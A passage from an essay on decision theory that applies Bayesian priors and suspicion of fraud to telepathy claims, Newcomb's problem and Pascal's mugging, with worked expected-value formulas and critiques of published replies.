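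In reality tricks are possible, and anyone watching Mr Smith would suspect one long before the tenth answer. The method therefore works only if the person using it imagines that tricks are impossible. *I need help*, a LessWrong post asking about the method, suggests having Omega guarantee that Smith cannot see the paper or cheat in any other way. Jaynes argues that the method's answer still applies in the real world, because learning that people can cheat doesn't change how probable telepathy was to begin with.

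Other people would get very different answers. *A Skeptical Eye on Psi* (Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues, 2017) quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that he would have liked to discredit psychic phenomena, but that "the statistical evidence, at least for telepathy, is overwhelming". Turing must have started with a higher prior for telepathy than Jaynes, or a lower one for fraud and error. Good's method can reveal a difference like this, but not who is right.

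### Changing the prior after the sky opens

Unlike either of the people in his stories, Yudkowsky would refuse the five dollars at first and accept that this commits him to a probability of about 1/N. If the sky then opened, he would decide he had a lot to rethink, and he would hand over the money and ask whether he could pay another twenty for some further requests. He jokes to the mugger, "You turned into a cat", a reference to his Harry Potter fan fiction, in which a boy who knows some physics sees a professor do that.

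Yudkowsky argues that someone with good priors should hardly ever meet strong evidence for a claim she considered almost impossible. Suppose she gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰. Bayes's rule would move her to 10⁻⁹⁰, which is still practically nothing. Yudkowsky thinks she should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake.

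He admits that this is incoherent. For any claim A and evidence E,

P(A) ≥ P(A | E) × P(E).

If the chance of seeing the sky open is 10⁻²⁰, and a person would be 10 per cent sure of the mugger's claim after seeing it, her credence in the claim must already be at least 10⁻²¹, so it cannot be as low as one in a googolplex.

Yudkowsky's defence is that people cannot work out everything their beliefs imply. Someone might give a mathematical statement a probability of 50 per cent, then raise it to 91 per cent after seeing a step that makes the statement nearly obvious. She has learned what her own assumptions implied without learning anything new about the world. Seeing something impossible could similarly lead her to notice a bad assumption behind her prior.

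This seems reasonable as a description of how people correct themselves. When Kelvin's successors learned about radioactivity, they changed his model of the Earth rather than slightly adjusting its probabilities. But as a rule it is badly incomplete. Yudkowsky calls it underspecified, which matters because he wants a prior that somebody could build into an AI. He doesn't explain how strong the evidence must be before a person reconsiders, or what the new prior should be. He says he would listen very carefully to the mugger's explanation of where he had gone wrong, which is a risky way to choose a prior if the mugger may be a powerful deceiver.

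One critic agreed that a person should refuse before the sky opens and pay afterwards, but thought that an ordinary prior could justify both. People who paid for words alone would attract con men, but nobody who could split the sky would need to do it for five dollars. Refusing would then reflect a policy about strangers with stories rather than a credence of one in a googolplex. Another reader pointed out that the losses to con men are finite, so without some very severe penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs them. In one of his replies, the critic conceded that his probability really was that low before he saw anything, so the policy doesn't fully replace the low prior.

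The mugger then closes the sky, explains that the whole display was imaginary, and applies Good's method. He argues that Yudkowsky has just imagined taking him seriously, and that no human experience could have a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶, so Yudkowsky's prior must have been at least one divided by that number. Even a probability that absurdly small, multiplied by enough lives, is worth five dollars. Yudkowsky refuses. He would revise his prior only if he actually saw the evidence, because until then he has no reason to think he made a mistake.

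The woman can resist a similar argument without being incoherent. Suppose the stranger had lifted nothing and had only asked her to imagine the car going up. If she pictured it rising by his power, with no trick, she would feel almost certain that he was genuine. She might then multiply that near-certainty by the chance of seeing a car float, about 10⁻⁸, and conclude that her prior should be about 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹². But nearly all of that 10⁻⁸ comes from tricks and mistakes, which she left out when she imagined the scene. With them included, she would be only about 0.01 per cent sure after seeing the car float, and multiplying that by 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁻¹² again.

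## Newcomb's problem when the predictor may be a fraud

With most offers, the more the woman suspects a trick, the less reason she has to go along. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because a player who thinks the being is a fraud may have a better reason to play along than one who believes in it.

### Two boxes and two theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A being with an excellent record has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

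*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, included Nozick's account of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the problem. Eighty-nine would take one box and 37 both. Thirteen thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought such a predictor would lead to a logical contradiction, and five recommended cheating.

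Evidential decision theory tells the player to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. As Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* explains, she imagines being told that she has made each choice in turn. Let r be the predictor's accuracy, and suppose it is the same whichever choice she makes. If every dollar is worth the same to her, the expected values are

one box: r × $1,000,000

both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000,000.

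One-boxing is better when r is greater than 0.001 + 1 − r, which means the predictor must be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. At exactly 50.05 per cent, the player is indifferent. At 99 per cent, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The predictor has to be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Of the 126 letter writers who chose one of the two standard answers, about 71 per cent would take one box. With this group, a predictor who filled the opaque box for everybody would be right about 71 per cent of the time, which looks far better than the break-even rate of 50.05 per cent. But a player who knew his method should take both boxes, because the million would be there either way.

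Under causal decision theory, she should choose the act with the best expected effects. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing she does now will change that. If m is her credence that it is there, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of m × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever m is. As Nozick points out in Gardner's column, causal theorists expect to find the opaque box empty and get $1,000, but they still think it is better to take both.

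### Suspicion as a reason to take one box

*Is Omega Impossible?* favors taking one box because Omega is probably a con man. A magician can get a signed card into a sealed envelope by pushing it through a razor-cut slit after the spectator signs it. According to the post, the opaque box probably has a similar trick that lets the con man get the million in if the player takes one box and out if she takes both. The post favors taking both only if the player understands the trick well enough to be sure of beating it.

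According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), the philosopher P. McKay suggested in 2004 that a sufficiently reliable predictor would undermine the player's belief that her choice can't affect what is in the box. She might come to suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating".

To see how much suspicion this takes, let g be the player's credence that she faces a real predictor of accuracy r, and s her credence that she faces a trickster who changes the box after she chooses, always filling it for one-boxers and emptying it for two-boxers. In all the remaining cases, the contents are fixed and have nothing to do with her choice. Let k be the chance that the million is there in those cases. Then

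P(million | one box) = gr + s + (1 − g − s)k

P(million | both boxes) = g(1 − r) + (1 − g − s)k.

The difference is g(2r − 1) + s. Taking one box costs her a certain $1,000, which is a thousandth of the million, so evidential theory recommends one box when

g(2r − 1) + s > 0.001.

Causal theory counts only what her choice brings about. If a real predictor's boxes are already fixed, her choice has no effect on them, and the term with g drops out. But her choice does affect what the trickster does, so causal theory recommends one box when

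s > 0.001.

A causal theorist who would take both boxes from a real Omega should therefore take one box if she thinks the chance of this kind of trick is greater than 1 in 1,000.

Suppose the stranger on the street had lifted the car and then set out two boxes instead of asking for $100. After the display, the woman's credence that he was genuine was 10⁻⁴. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, g(2r − 1) is 0.000098. The table gives the expected gain from taking one box instead of both.

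| Credence in a trickster (s) | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$902 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$402 | −$500 |
| 0.00095 | +$48 | −$50 |
| 0.01 | +$9,098 | +$9,000 |
| 0.5 | +$499,098 | +$499,000 |

The theories disagree only if s lies between 0.000902 and 0.001. Whether the box has a false bottom matters far more to this woman than the argument philosophers have had about Newcomb's problem for more than 50 years.

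The trickster in these formulas must have a million dollars and be willing to give it away, and most frauds meet neither condition. A swindler who wanted to save his $1,000 would leave the opaque box empty and persuade people to take only that one. He belongs among the remaining cases, and the woman should take both boxes from him. After the car went up, she was 99.99 per cent sure of fraud or error, but that doesn't make s 0.9999. If only one such deception in 2,000 would pay a one-boxer, s is about 0.0005 and she should take both boxes.

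The size of the prize also matters. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, cut the million to $10,000 because he found it hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. The $1,000 is then a tenth of the prize, which raises the accuracy that evidential theory requires to 55 per cent and the suspicion that causal theory requires to 10 per cent. However, many more tricksters can afford a prize of $10,000 than one of a million.

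### What could produce 100 correct predictions

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has predicted all 100 games correctly, and every one-boxer has received a million dollars. If those players were honest, somebody paid them, so a trickster with money is no longer far-fetched. A real predictor with 99 per cent accuracy would get all 100 games right about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while a competent trickster would do it nearly every time. The perfect record therefore favours the trickster, but only by a factor of about 2.7.

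Somebody may also have selected which games went into the record. A man who guessed by tossing a coin would be right in about 100 games out of 200, and he could publish only those. A reader of a blog post about Newcomb's problem suggested a way to make such a record convincing to the player herself. The organiser recruits a few thousand volunteers, gives each of them several practice games with boxes filled in advance, and sends home everyone whose choice doesn't match the prediction. If the predictions are coin tosses, about two of 2,048 volunteers will see ten correct predictions in a row. Neither has any reason to expect the next prediction to be correct, so each should take both boxes.

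The earlier winners could also be accomplices who return their millions afterward. Their winnings would then be no evidence of what the box holds for a stranger, and leaving it empty would cost the predictor the least.

Finally, the being may be guessing from what people have said. A commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* pointed out that a predictor who asked people what they would do might beat chance, because some people are honest. The right response to that predictor is to promise to take one box and then take both. Another commenter thought he could predict from Yudkowsky's published writing that Yudkowsky would one-box. But if Yudkowsky knew that the prediction was based on his writing, his choice would tell him nothing more about the box, so even evidential decision theory would have him take both. The reply was that Omega must also rely on some kind of evidence. That is true, but the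 player doesn't normally know what the evidence is or which choice it suggests she will make, so her own choice is a clue to it.

| Explanation | Chance of 100 out of 100 | Evidential theory | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real predictor, 99% accurate | 37% | One box | Both |
| Box changed after the choice | almost 100% | One box | One box |
| Selected reports or accomplices | almost 100% | Both | Both |
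| Guesses from public statements, 90% accurate | 0.003% | One box, unless she knows what the guess was based on | Both |

A long record of correct predictions is good evidence that the predictor isn't a mediocre guesser, who would have made mistakes by now. But it can't distinguish a real predictor from a fraud who relies on sleight of hand or selected cases, and the advice on whether to take one box or both depends on which it is.

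She could learn more by having someone watch the inside of the opaque box. Suppose her credence is 1 per cent that the predictor is real, 50 per cent that he is a trickster, and 49 per cent that the contents are fixed and unrelated to her choice. Under both evidential and causal theory, she should take one box. She then asks the organiser to fit the opaque box with a glass back, and a friend watches through it while several other people play. He reports that no money was added or removed after the players chose. If he would have missed only one trick in 10,000, her credence in a trickster falls to about 0.01 per cent and her credence in a real predictor rises to about 2 per cent. She should still take one box under evidential theory, but under causal theory she should now take both, because she is more confident that nobody is cheating.

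### Acting on a pattern that nobody can explain

Some philosophers think causal theorists should take one box even after the friend's report. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, start from an example by Michael Dummett. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for the man to keep saying "Click!", even though each letter was written before he spoke.

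If saying "Click!" costs tuppence, the example becomes a Newcomb problem. The envelope already contains a bill or it doesn't, and in either case the speaker could save tuppence by keeping quiet. By 1964 Dummett was willing to call such a connection backward causation. If it is, saying "Click!" causes the absence of a bill, and causal decision theory also recommends saying it.

Price and Liu argue that this leaves causal theorists with an unpleasant choice. They can define causes by an independent rule, such as that a cause never comes after its effect, but then they have to explain why a sensible person should ignore a reliable pattern merely because it breaks the rule. Or they can say that one thing causes another when it makes sense to do the first to get the second. But then they have to know whether one-boxing makes sense before they can say what causes what, so they can't use their theory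 to find out whether it does.

This bears on the assumption that a real predictor's boxes are already fixed. After the friend's report, the woman's credence in a real predictor was 2 per cent. If she thought there was one chance in 20 that such a predictor worked by backward causation, the chance that her choice would cause the million to be there would be

0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.00108,

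which is just enough for causal theory to recommend one box.

Dummett's example depends on the man having no ordinary explanation for the pattern. Most people who noticed it would wonder whether somebody in the house was hiding the bills, and they would be right to keep wondering for a long time. If a trickster is at work, the woman's choice can affect what is in the box without backward causation, so even a small chance of trickery can be enough for causal decision theory to recommend taking only that box.

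### Tossing a quantum coin

*Cheating Omega*, a LessWrong post, proposes a way to do slightly better than one-boxing. The player tosses two quantum coins, which are as unpredictable as the clicks of a Geiger counter. She takes both boxes if they both come up tails, and one box otherwise. Omega knows about the plan but can't foresee the tosses, so its best prediction is that she will take one box, and it puts in the million. Her expected winnings are

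(3 × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000) / 4 = $1,000,250.

She can push the expected gain towards $500 by making two-boxing almost as likely as one-boxing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for her to gain. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, tossing the two coins is worth $990,250 on average, compared with $990,000 for taking one box.

Nozick had anticipated this. In his version, the being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that the player will base her choice on a random event. Her two coins would then earn her an expected $250 in total.

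A trickster would do even more damage to the plan than its $250 gain suggests, because he doesn't have to predict the coins. He waits until she has chosen. Three times in four he pays her the million, and otherwise she gets $1,000, for an average of $750,250. Randomising costs her $249,750 against him. If q is her chance of taking both boxes, and a real predictor doesn't punish randomising, her expected gain over one-boxing is

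q × ($1,000 − s × $1,000,000),

which is positive only if s is below 0.001. A player who has even a slight suspicion of sleight of hand should leave the coins in her pocket.

The coins are more useful for testing what the stranger is. Suppose she persuades him to play ten games for pennies and decides each one by tossing a quantum coin. A predictor who works by studying her brain should match the coin only about half the time, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten tosses. A trickster would match every toss. Ten matches would therefore be strong evidence against a predictor who obeys known physics. The remaining explanations would be sleight of hand and a being that can do what physics forbids, and she should give sleight of hand a much higher prior.

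A commenter on *Cheating Omega* imagined that Omega could link the box to the coins by quantum entanglement, so that the money appeared only if she took one box. The poster objected that this would let Omega change the contents after the choice, as with the razor slit.

The post ends with a story in which Omega admits that it can't predict anything. It guesses by tossing a quantum coin and has always been committed to destroying the universe if it guesses wrong, so nobody is ever left to remember a failure. Its record is selected, like that of the man who publishes only his hits, but Omega's selection also covers the current game. If the player survives, the box's contents will have matched her choice, so she takes one box. The next day she realizes that she had only Omega's word for this, and that it may have been bluffing.

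### A million to one against

The economist John Quiggin thinks the problem has a trivial solution. John Q (2016), in *Solving Newcomb’s problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory*, as he signs himself, asks how likely such a being is. If the chance were one in ten, he would train himself to be the sort of person who takes one box. A one-boxer would get $1,000,000 from the being instead of $1,000, so the expected gain would be

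0.1 × 999,000 = 99,900

(his post gives 99 000). But he would put the odds against such a being appearing at a million to one. At those odds the habit is worth about one dollar, too little to justify the effort of acquiring it. He also thinks that any being who appeared would be just as likely to believe that greed is good and reward people who take both boxes, so he won't try to acquire the habit. If Newcomb's being does appear, he will admit that he bet wrong, take both boxes and hope for the best.

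This is sound as an argument about which habits to acquire today. Causal theorists accept that a person should commit to one-boxing if she can do so before the predictor examines her, because the commitment then helps cause the million to be in the box. They can still say that making the commitment isn't worth a dollar's worth of trouble.

But a million to one is a prior. Someone who is looking at two boxes has to take account of their being there, and of whatever she knows about earlier games. The being who rewards greed may have been just as likely beforehand, but it would have left a different record. If both beings are 99 per cent accurate, a single game in which a one-boxer finds the million, or a two-boxer finds the box empty, is 99 times more likely with Newcomb's being. Three such games change the odds from even to about 970,000 to 1. Without any record, and with only the being's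 word for its rules, the two possibilities do cancel. If h is the credence in a being with the opposite policy and the same accuracy, evidential theory recommends one box when

(g − h)(2r − 1) + s > 0.001,

and if g and h are equal, only s is left.

John Q doesn't mention s, but it matters a great deal given his opinions. Suppose he sees 100 players get what the rules promised and is then offered the boxes. If real predictors are as rare as he thinks, something other than a real predictor probably produced those results. He should take both boxes only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure that he isn't facing a trickster who will pay him for taking one. His disbelief in the being is therefore a poor reason to take both boxes, and may well be a good reason to take one.

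Several of his readers saw this. One thought it far more probable that the game was a scam nobody had figured out than that such a being existed. If he could check the record, he would conclude that somebody changed the boxes after the choice, and he would play along if he needed the money. Another quoted the advice the gambler Sky Masterson gets from his father in *Guys and Dolls*. His father warns him that a man will one day offer to bet that he can make the jack of spades jump out of a sealed pack and squirt cider in his ear, and tells him not to take the bet, because he will end up with an ear full of cider.

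Another reader wondered whether the being was a malicious prankster, in which case he would rather keep away from it. None of the formulas here cover that possibility, because they all assume that a box is, at worst, empty.

### Ruling out the trick by stipulation

Two readers objected that John Q was disputing a premise of Newcomb's problem, namely that the being exists. Nozick's player has "enormous confidence" in the being's predictions, knows the rules, and knows that the being fills the boxes before she chooses. Nozick lets readers imagine the being as God or as a graduate student from another planet who has measured people's brains.

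These stipulations are meant to set two principles against each other. *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for a reissued book on decision theory, describes the problem as a conflict between Richard Jeffrey's theory of expected utility and the principle of dominance. Jeffrey's theory, like evidential theory, weights each payoff by its probability given the act. Under dominance, a person should choose an act if it turns out better than the other whatever the facts are. The two principles nearly always recommend the same act, so an unusual case is needed to separate them.

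Nozick also constructed cases without a predictor. In one, which involves no offer that could be fraudulent, a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. T didn't have the gene. The man would slightly prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Nozick says the man's reasoning would be "perfectly wild" if he chose baseball to avoid evidence that he had the gene, since his choice can't change who his father was. Nozick takes this to support dominance, and with it two-boxing.

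The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that cases like this aren't enough to let us do without the predictor and the suspicion about him. He reasons, according to *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), that the man already knows how strongly he feels drawn to scholarship. The gene influences his career only through that attraction, so once he has taken the attraction into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about the gene. Evidential theory then recommends the academic career as well, and the conflict between the theories disappears. Arif Ahmed, who edited the book in which Bermúdez's essay appeared, replies that people can have desires they don't know about. Bermúdez answers that a person who doesn't know what she wants can't see the conflict.

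If Bermúdez is right, a clear conflict needs something like a predictor who can foresee the choice in a way the player can't discount. In a story with such a predictor, the player also needs some reason to believe that he has this ability and isn't touching the boxes. The story can stipulate how accurate he is and when he filled the boxes, without making him honest in general. In the letters column, Nozick says that it would make no significant difference if the opaque box had a transparent back and somebody had been staring into it for a week. That is correct for his player, who already knows that the contents are fixed, but it could change whether the woman on the street takes one box or both.

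McKay's suspicion of cheating goes wrong here as an answer to Nozick. Slezak rightly objects that McKay isn't free to retell the story in a way that removes the puzzle.

### Whether anyone could face the problem

Slezak has a more radical view, that neither answer is right because the problem is ill-formed. He compares it to the Liar paradox, the sentence that says of itself that it is false. Take a player who reasons as follows:

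- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together these imply that she chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. In his view, the demon only mirrors the player's choice, and she is trying to outwit herself.

Jeffrey, whose theory Nozick had used to state the problem, came to a similar view late in life. He had once called the problem a rock on which Bayesianism must founder. In his last book, published in 2004 after his death, he denied that Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem and compared it to the staircase in M. C. Escher's picture, which people climb forever without getting any higher.

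The contradiction arises only for a player who tries to do the opposite of what the demon predicts. An ordinary two-boxer expects the demon to have foreseen her choice and takes both boxes anyway, and the demon can correctly predict this without contradiction. Slezak also describes a demon that is right 95 per cent of the time, so it can be wrong. He also proposes a way to stage the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on a person's scalp can pick up brain activity about 400 milliseconds before she is aware of deciding, and a computer could use that activity to fill the box or leave it empty. If that worked, at least one version of the problem could occur.

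In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) make the milder criticism that the story doesn't specify how the prediction and the choice are related. One-boxers assume that the predictor's accuracy is fixed, so the probability of each prediction depends on what the player does. Two-boxers assume that the player can choose independently of the prediction. Each answer is correct on its own assumption, but the two assumptions can't both be true. Newcomb, a friend of Benford's, said he would just take the one box because there was no point in fighting a godlike being.

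A defender of causal theory could object that the prediction can depend on the player's character without depending on anything she does now, so probabilities alone don't settle the matter. But the criticism fits a suspicious player well. The boxes' contents depend on her choice if the predictor is a trickster, but not if its record was selected. Until she knows which is true, she hasn't been told enough to play the game Nozick described.

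thiagovscoelho concludes that anyone who thinks she is facing Newcomb's problem should change her mind about that. To know that her act will match the prediction, she would have to know both of them, or know of some mechanism that connects them. If the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no real choice. If it leaves the choice open, she can't know in advance that the two will match.

This argument seems too quick. People can know that a photocopy matches a letter they haven't read, because they know how photocopiers work. And a mechanism could predict her choice by copying her deliberation instead of bypassing it. She would still be choosing, and the copy would reach the same decision for the same reasons.

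But the practical advice still holds even though the argument fails. Slezak remarks that if people came across a real Escher staircase, they would look for an explanation consistent with geometry and physics. The psychologist Richard Gregory showed how such an encounter could happen, using a real object that looks like an impossible triangle. The more firmly someone believes that Newcomb's problem can't occur, the more credence she must give to a trick when it seems to occur, and the stronger her reason to take one box may become.

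### Falsehoods that a predictor may have to tell

*Omega lies*, another LessWrong post, points out that Omega may have to say something false to make its prediction. If it predicts the woman's choice by simulating her, it has to tell the simulated woman that it has already filled the boxes. That isn't true yet, because Omega runs the simulation to decide what to put in them. Even if it uses another method, it has to work out how she would react if she trusted a statement that would be false at the time.

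Some readers replied that Omega might not need a simulation, just as nobody needs to simulate a cannonball in detail to know that one flying east will land to the east. Others doubted that such a shortcut could predict a difficult human choice with near-perfect accuracy. But a shortcut could certainly work for a predictor that only needs to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Another suggestion was that Omega could tell the truth by saying, "Either I am simulating you or I have already made my prediction." But this changes the problem for a causal theorist. Let c be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about what the real woman receives. If she is simulated, taking one box causes Omega to put in the million. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. Causal theory then recommends one box when

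c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

or when c is greater than 1/1001. Somebody who thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the real woman is far above that.

One reader disagreed, assuming that a simulated player would value simulated money as much as the real player valued real money. If Omega had to run many simulations, the player would probably be in one of them and might as well take both boxes. The argument for one box requires her to care more about the real player, who will get the million, than about a simulated payout that may vanish with her when the simulation ends.

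The condition for c is almost the same as the condition for a trickster because, in both cases, somebody has told her that the contents of the box are settled when they may not be. Causal theory recommends one box if there is more than about one chance in 1,000 that they aren't settled, whether because a con man can still secretly change them or because a truthful predictor hasn't finished predicting. The friend behind the glass would help her catch the con man, but he couldn't help her find out whether she was the simulation, because a simulated friend would report whatever Omega had calculated that he would see.

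## Small payments for enormous promises

After the car floated, the woman's credence that the stranger was genuine was almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which made his promise of a million dollars worth about a cent less than the $100 he wanted. Suppose she keeps her money, and he promises two million instead. If she believes him exactly as much as before, the promise is now worth about $200 and she should pay, even though he has only named a larger sum and shown her no new evidence.

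Pascal's mugging is the extreme version of this. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument that people should try to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward is worth a finite sacrifice. Critics can attribute the wager's problems to its use of infinity, but Pascal's mugging involves only finite numbers.

### A threat and an offer

In Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, which gave the problem its name, a man demands five dollars. He says that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he is paid, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

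The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in all. Adding a fourth arrow gives a vastly larger number.

Like a googolplex, 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short definition, so the complexity penalty is too small to offset its size. Yudkowsky notes that the probability of the mugger's story could have enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible, and multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Most people would laugh and walk on. He worried about an AI that would do the multiplication and act on the result, with no separate sense that it was absurd. He had no satisfactory solution, but he would sooner have doubted his grasp of rationality than paid the mugger.

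Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer and used numbers short enough to write on one line. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring him much more the next day. Pascal isn't interested until the mugger claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have the power to grant any finite amount of happiness.

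Pascal gives the magic powers a credence of one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). He puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, and each further happy day is worth as much as the last. A promise of 10 quadrillion days would therefore break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, for an expected gain of

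10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no mistake in this and gives him the wallet.

### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on four premises:

- Value has no ceiling, so 1,000 quadrillion happy days are 1,000 quadrillion times as good as one.
- Every probability counts in proportion to its size, however small it is.
- Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver stays above some fixed level, however much he promises.
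- Paying makes the enormous reward more probable than refusing does.

If all four are true, the mugger only has to promise more than the price divided by Pascal's credence. Each of the main replies denies one of the four.

Yudkowsky's version also allows a reply that Bostrom's does not. According to the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a person can commit to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This policy rules out paying Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens to kill people, but not Bostrom's, who proposes a trade.

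### Promises that become harder to believe

Early in the dialogue, before anyone mentions magic, Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would pay him 100 livres. The mugger promptly offers 20,000. At the same credence that would be worth 20 livres, twice what is in the wallet. But Pascal says that he finds the larger promise much less credible, and doubts that the man has so much money. He should refuse if his credence is below

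10 / 20,000 = 1/2,000,

so it is enough for him to believe the promise of 20,000 livres less than half as much as the promise of 100.

More generally, let c be the price, m the amount promised and p(m) the credence that the mugger will deliver it. Refusing is right for every possible promise if

p(m) < c/m for every m.

Each time the promise doubles, the highest credence at which Pascal can refuse halves. To keep refusing, he may lower his credence in jumps, but over the long run it must fall at least as fast as the promise rises. Suppose it only halved each time the promise grew tenfold. The expected value would then grow fivefold at each step. If the mugger started at 100 livres and Pascal's credence at 1 in 1,000, three steps would bring the promise to 100,000 livres and the credence to 1 in 8,000. The expected value would be 12.5 livres, more than the mugger asks for, so Pascal should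 pay.

Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game. One player names a number n, the other then names a number m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is more than 1, so nobody would want to go first. Pascal goes first by stating his credence before he hears the promise, and the mugger then picks a number to beat it. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification* makes the same objection in logical terms. The mugger argues that for every probability there is a large enough promise, but the probability should depend on the promise. Baumann also notes that Bostrom's mugger never disputes Pascal's doubts about the 20,000 livres.

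The game shows how Pascal could keep his wallet, but not that the credence he needs is reasonable. If he waits for the number and then picks a probability just small enough to justify refusing, he isn't estimating anything. If the mugger promises money, Pascal has a good reason to lower his credence, because few people own 20,000 livres, but there is no such obvious limit on what magic could provide. The leverage penalty would give him a reason if the mugger were offering to save other people, but the happy days he offers are all for Pascal himself.

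A reader of *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* wanted to extend the condition to every event, so that probability times value must always stay below some limit. Another reader asked what the limit should be. If it were 20 happy years, a mugger could take nearly everything a person owned. If it were much lower, she might not save for retirement, even though that is a real and fairly probable benefit. The condition therefore makes sense for promises backed only by someone's word, but not for everything a person might hope for.

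### One credence for every promise

Bostrom's mugger gets around the doubts about his wealth by asking how probable it is that he will keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous it may seem". Let q be Pascal's answer. A man who would keep every promise would keep this one, so at any given moment

p(m) ≥ q for every m.

If q stays above zero, p(m) cannot keep falling toward zero as m grows, so any promise larger than c/q is worth accepting. For Pascal, that means any promise of more than 10 quadrillion days.

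It is hard to say that q should be zero. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects to Baumann that the mugger would use the same magic for every promise. Someone who pays in gold needs more of it to keep a larger promise. But here nearly all of Pascal's doubt is about whether the magic exists, and that doubt is the same whether he is promised one day or a quadrillion.

A commenter replied that credence depends on what the mugger promises, since someone who gave him one chance in 10³⁰ of keeping any promise would still give him about an 80 per cent chance of managing an easy card trick. That is true, but it doesn't help Pascal. He needs a credence below q in the enormous promise, and the credence in the card trick is far above q.

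The promise is itself evidence, so his credence q may change when he hears it. If real operators from the Seventh Dimension are as likely as frauds to offer 1,000 quadrillion days, his credence stays at 10⁻¹⁶ and the surplus is still 99 days. If frauds are 1,000 times more likely to offer that many, his credence falls to about 10⁻¹⁹ and the promise is worth a tenth of a day, so he should refuse. The woman on the street can reason the same way about the second million. If a fraud is more than twice as likely as a genuine being to raise his offer after a refusal, her credence drops below 1 in 20,000 and she should keep her $100.

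This is the best reason for trusting large promises less, and it probably covers any offer a real person will ever make, but it doesn't cover every possible number. To protect Pascal from all of them, frauds would have to become more over-represented in proportion to the number promised, without limit. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one reader argued that once a number is too big to check, a liar has no reason to stop there. Another replied that a being who really could kill 3↑↑↑3 people would have no reason to lie about it, since the true figure was already frightening enough.

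Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who has learned his lesson. He won't state a credence for any promise whatever, but he offers a formula. For x days of bliss, his credence is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

The chance that the mugger keeps a promise of one day is about one in a billion, and no promise has an expected value above a millionth of a day. The mugger's target has to guess what the promise will be, and gives a promise of x days a probability of 1/2ˣ. The offer's expected value is then about two billionths of a day (the paper gives one billionth).

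The mugger calls in his Boss. She has arranged that if he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues will silently promise Pascal x days each. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's formula, so for large x each possible promise adds nearly a millionth of a day to the total. Because there are infinitely many possible promises, the total is infinite. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues has only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, but an infinite total divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite. For a while he switches to a formula that falls faster. Then the mugger asks why he didn't use that formula from the start, and Pascal admits that he chose it to keep his wallet.

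The Boss is less of a threat than Pascal thinks. Pascal gives a fixed credence to the claim that there are 2ˣ colleagues, however large x is, which is the same mistake that Bostrom's Pascal made about the promise. He should find 2¹⁰⁰ silent benefactors harder to believe in than four. But he can't tell from the dialogue how much harder, so he is still open to the charge of making up his probabilities to suit his financial interest.

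### Beings that would reward a refusal

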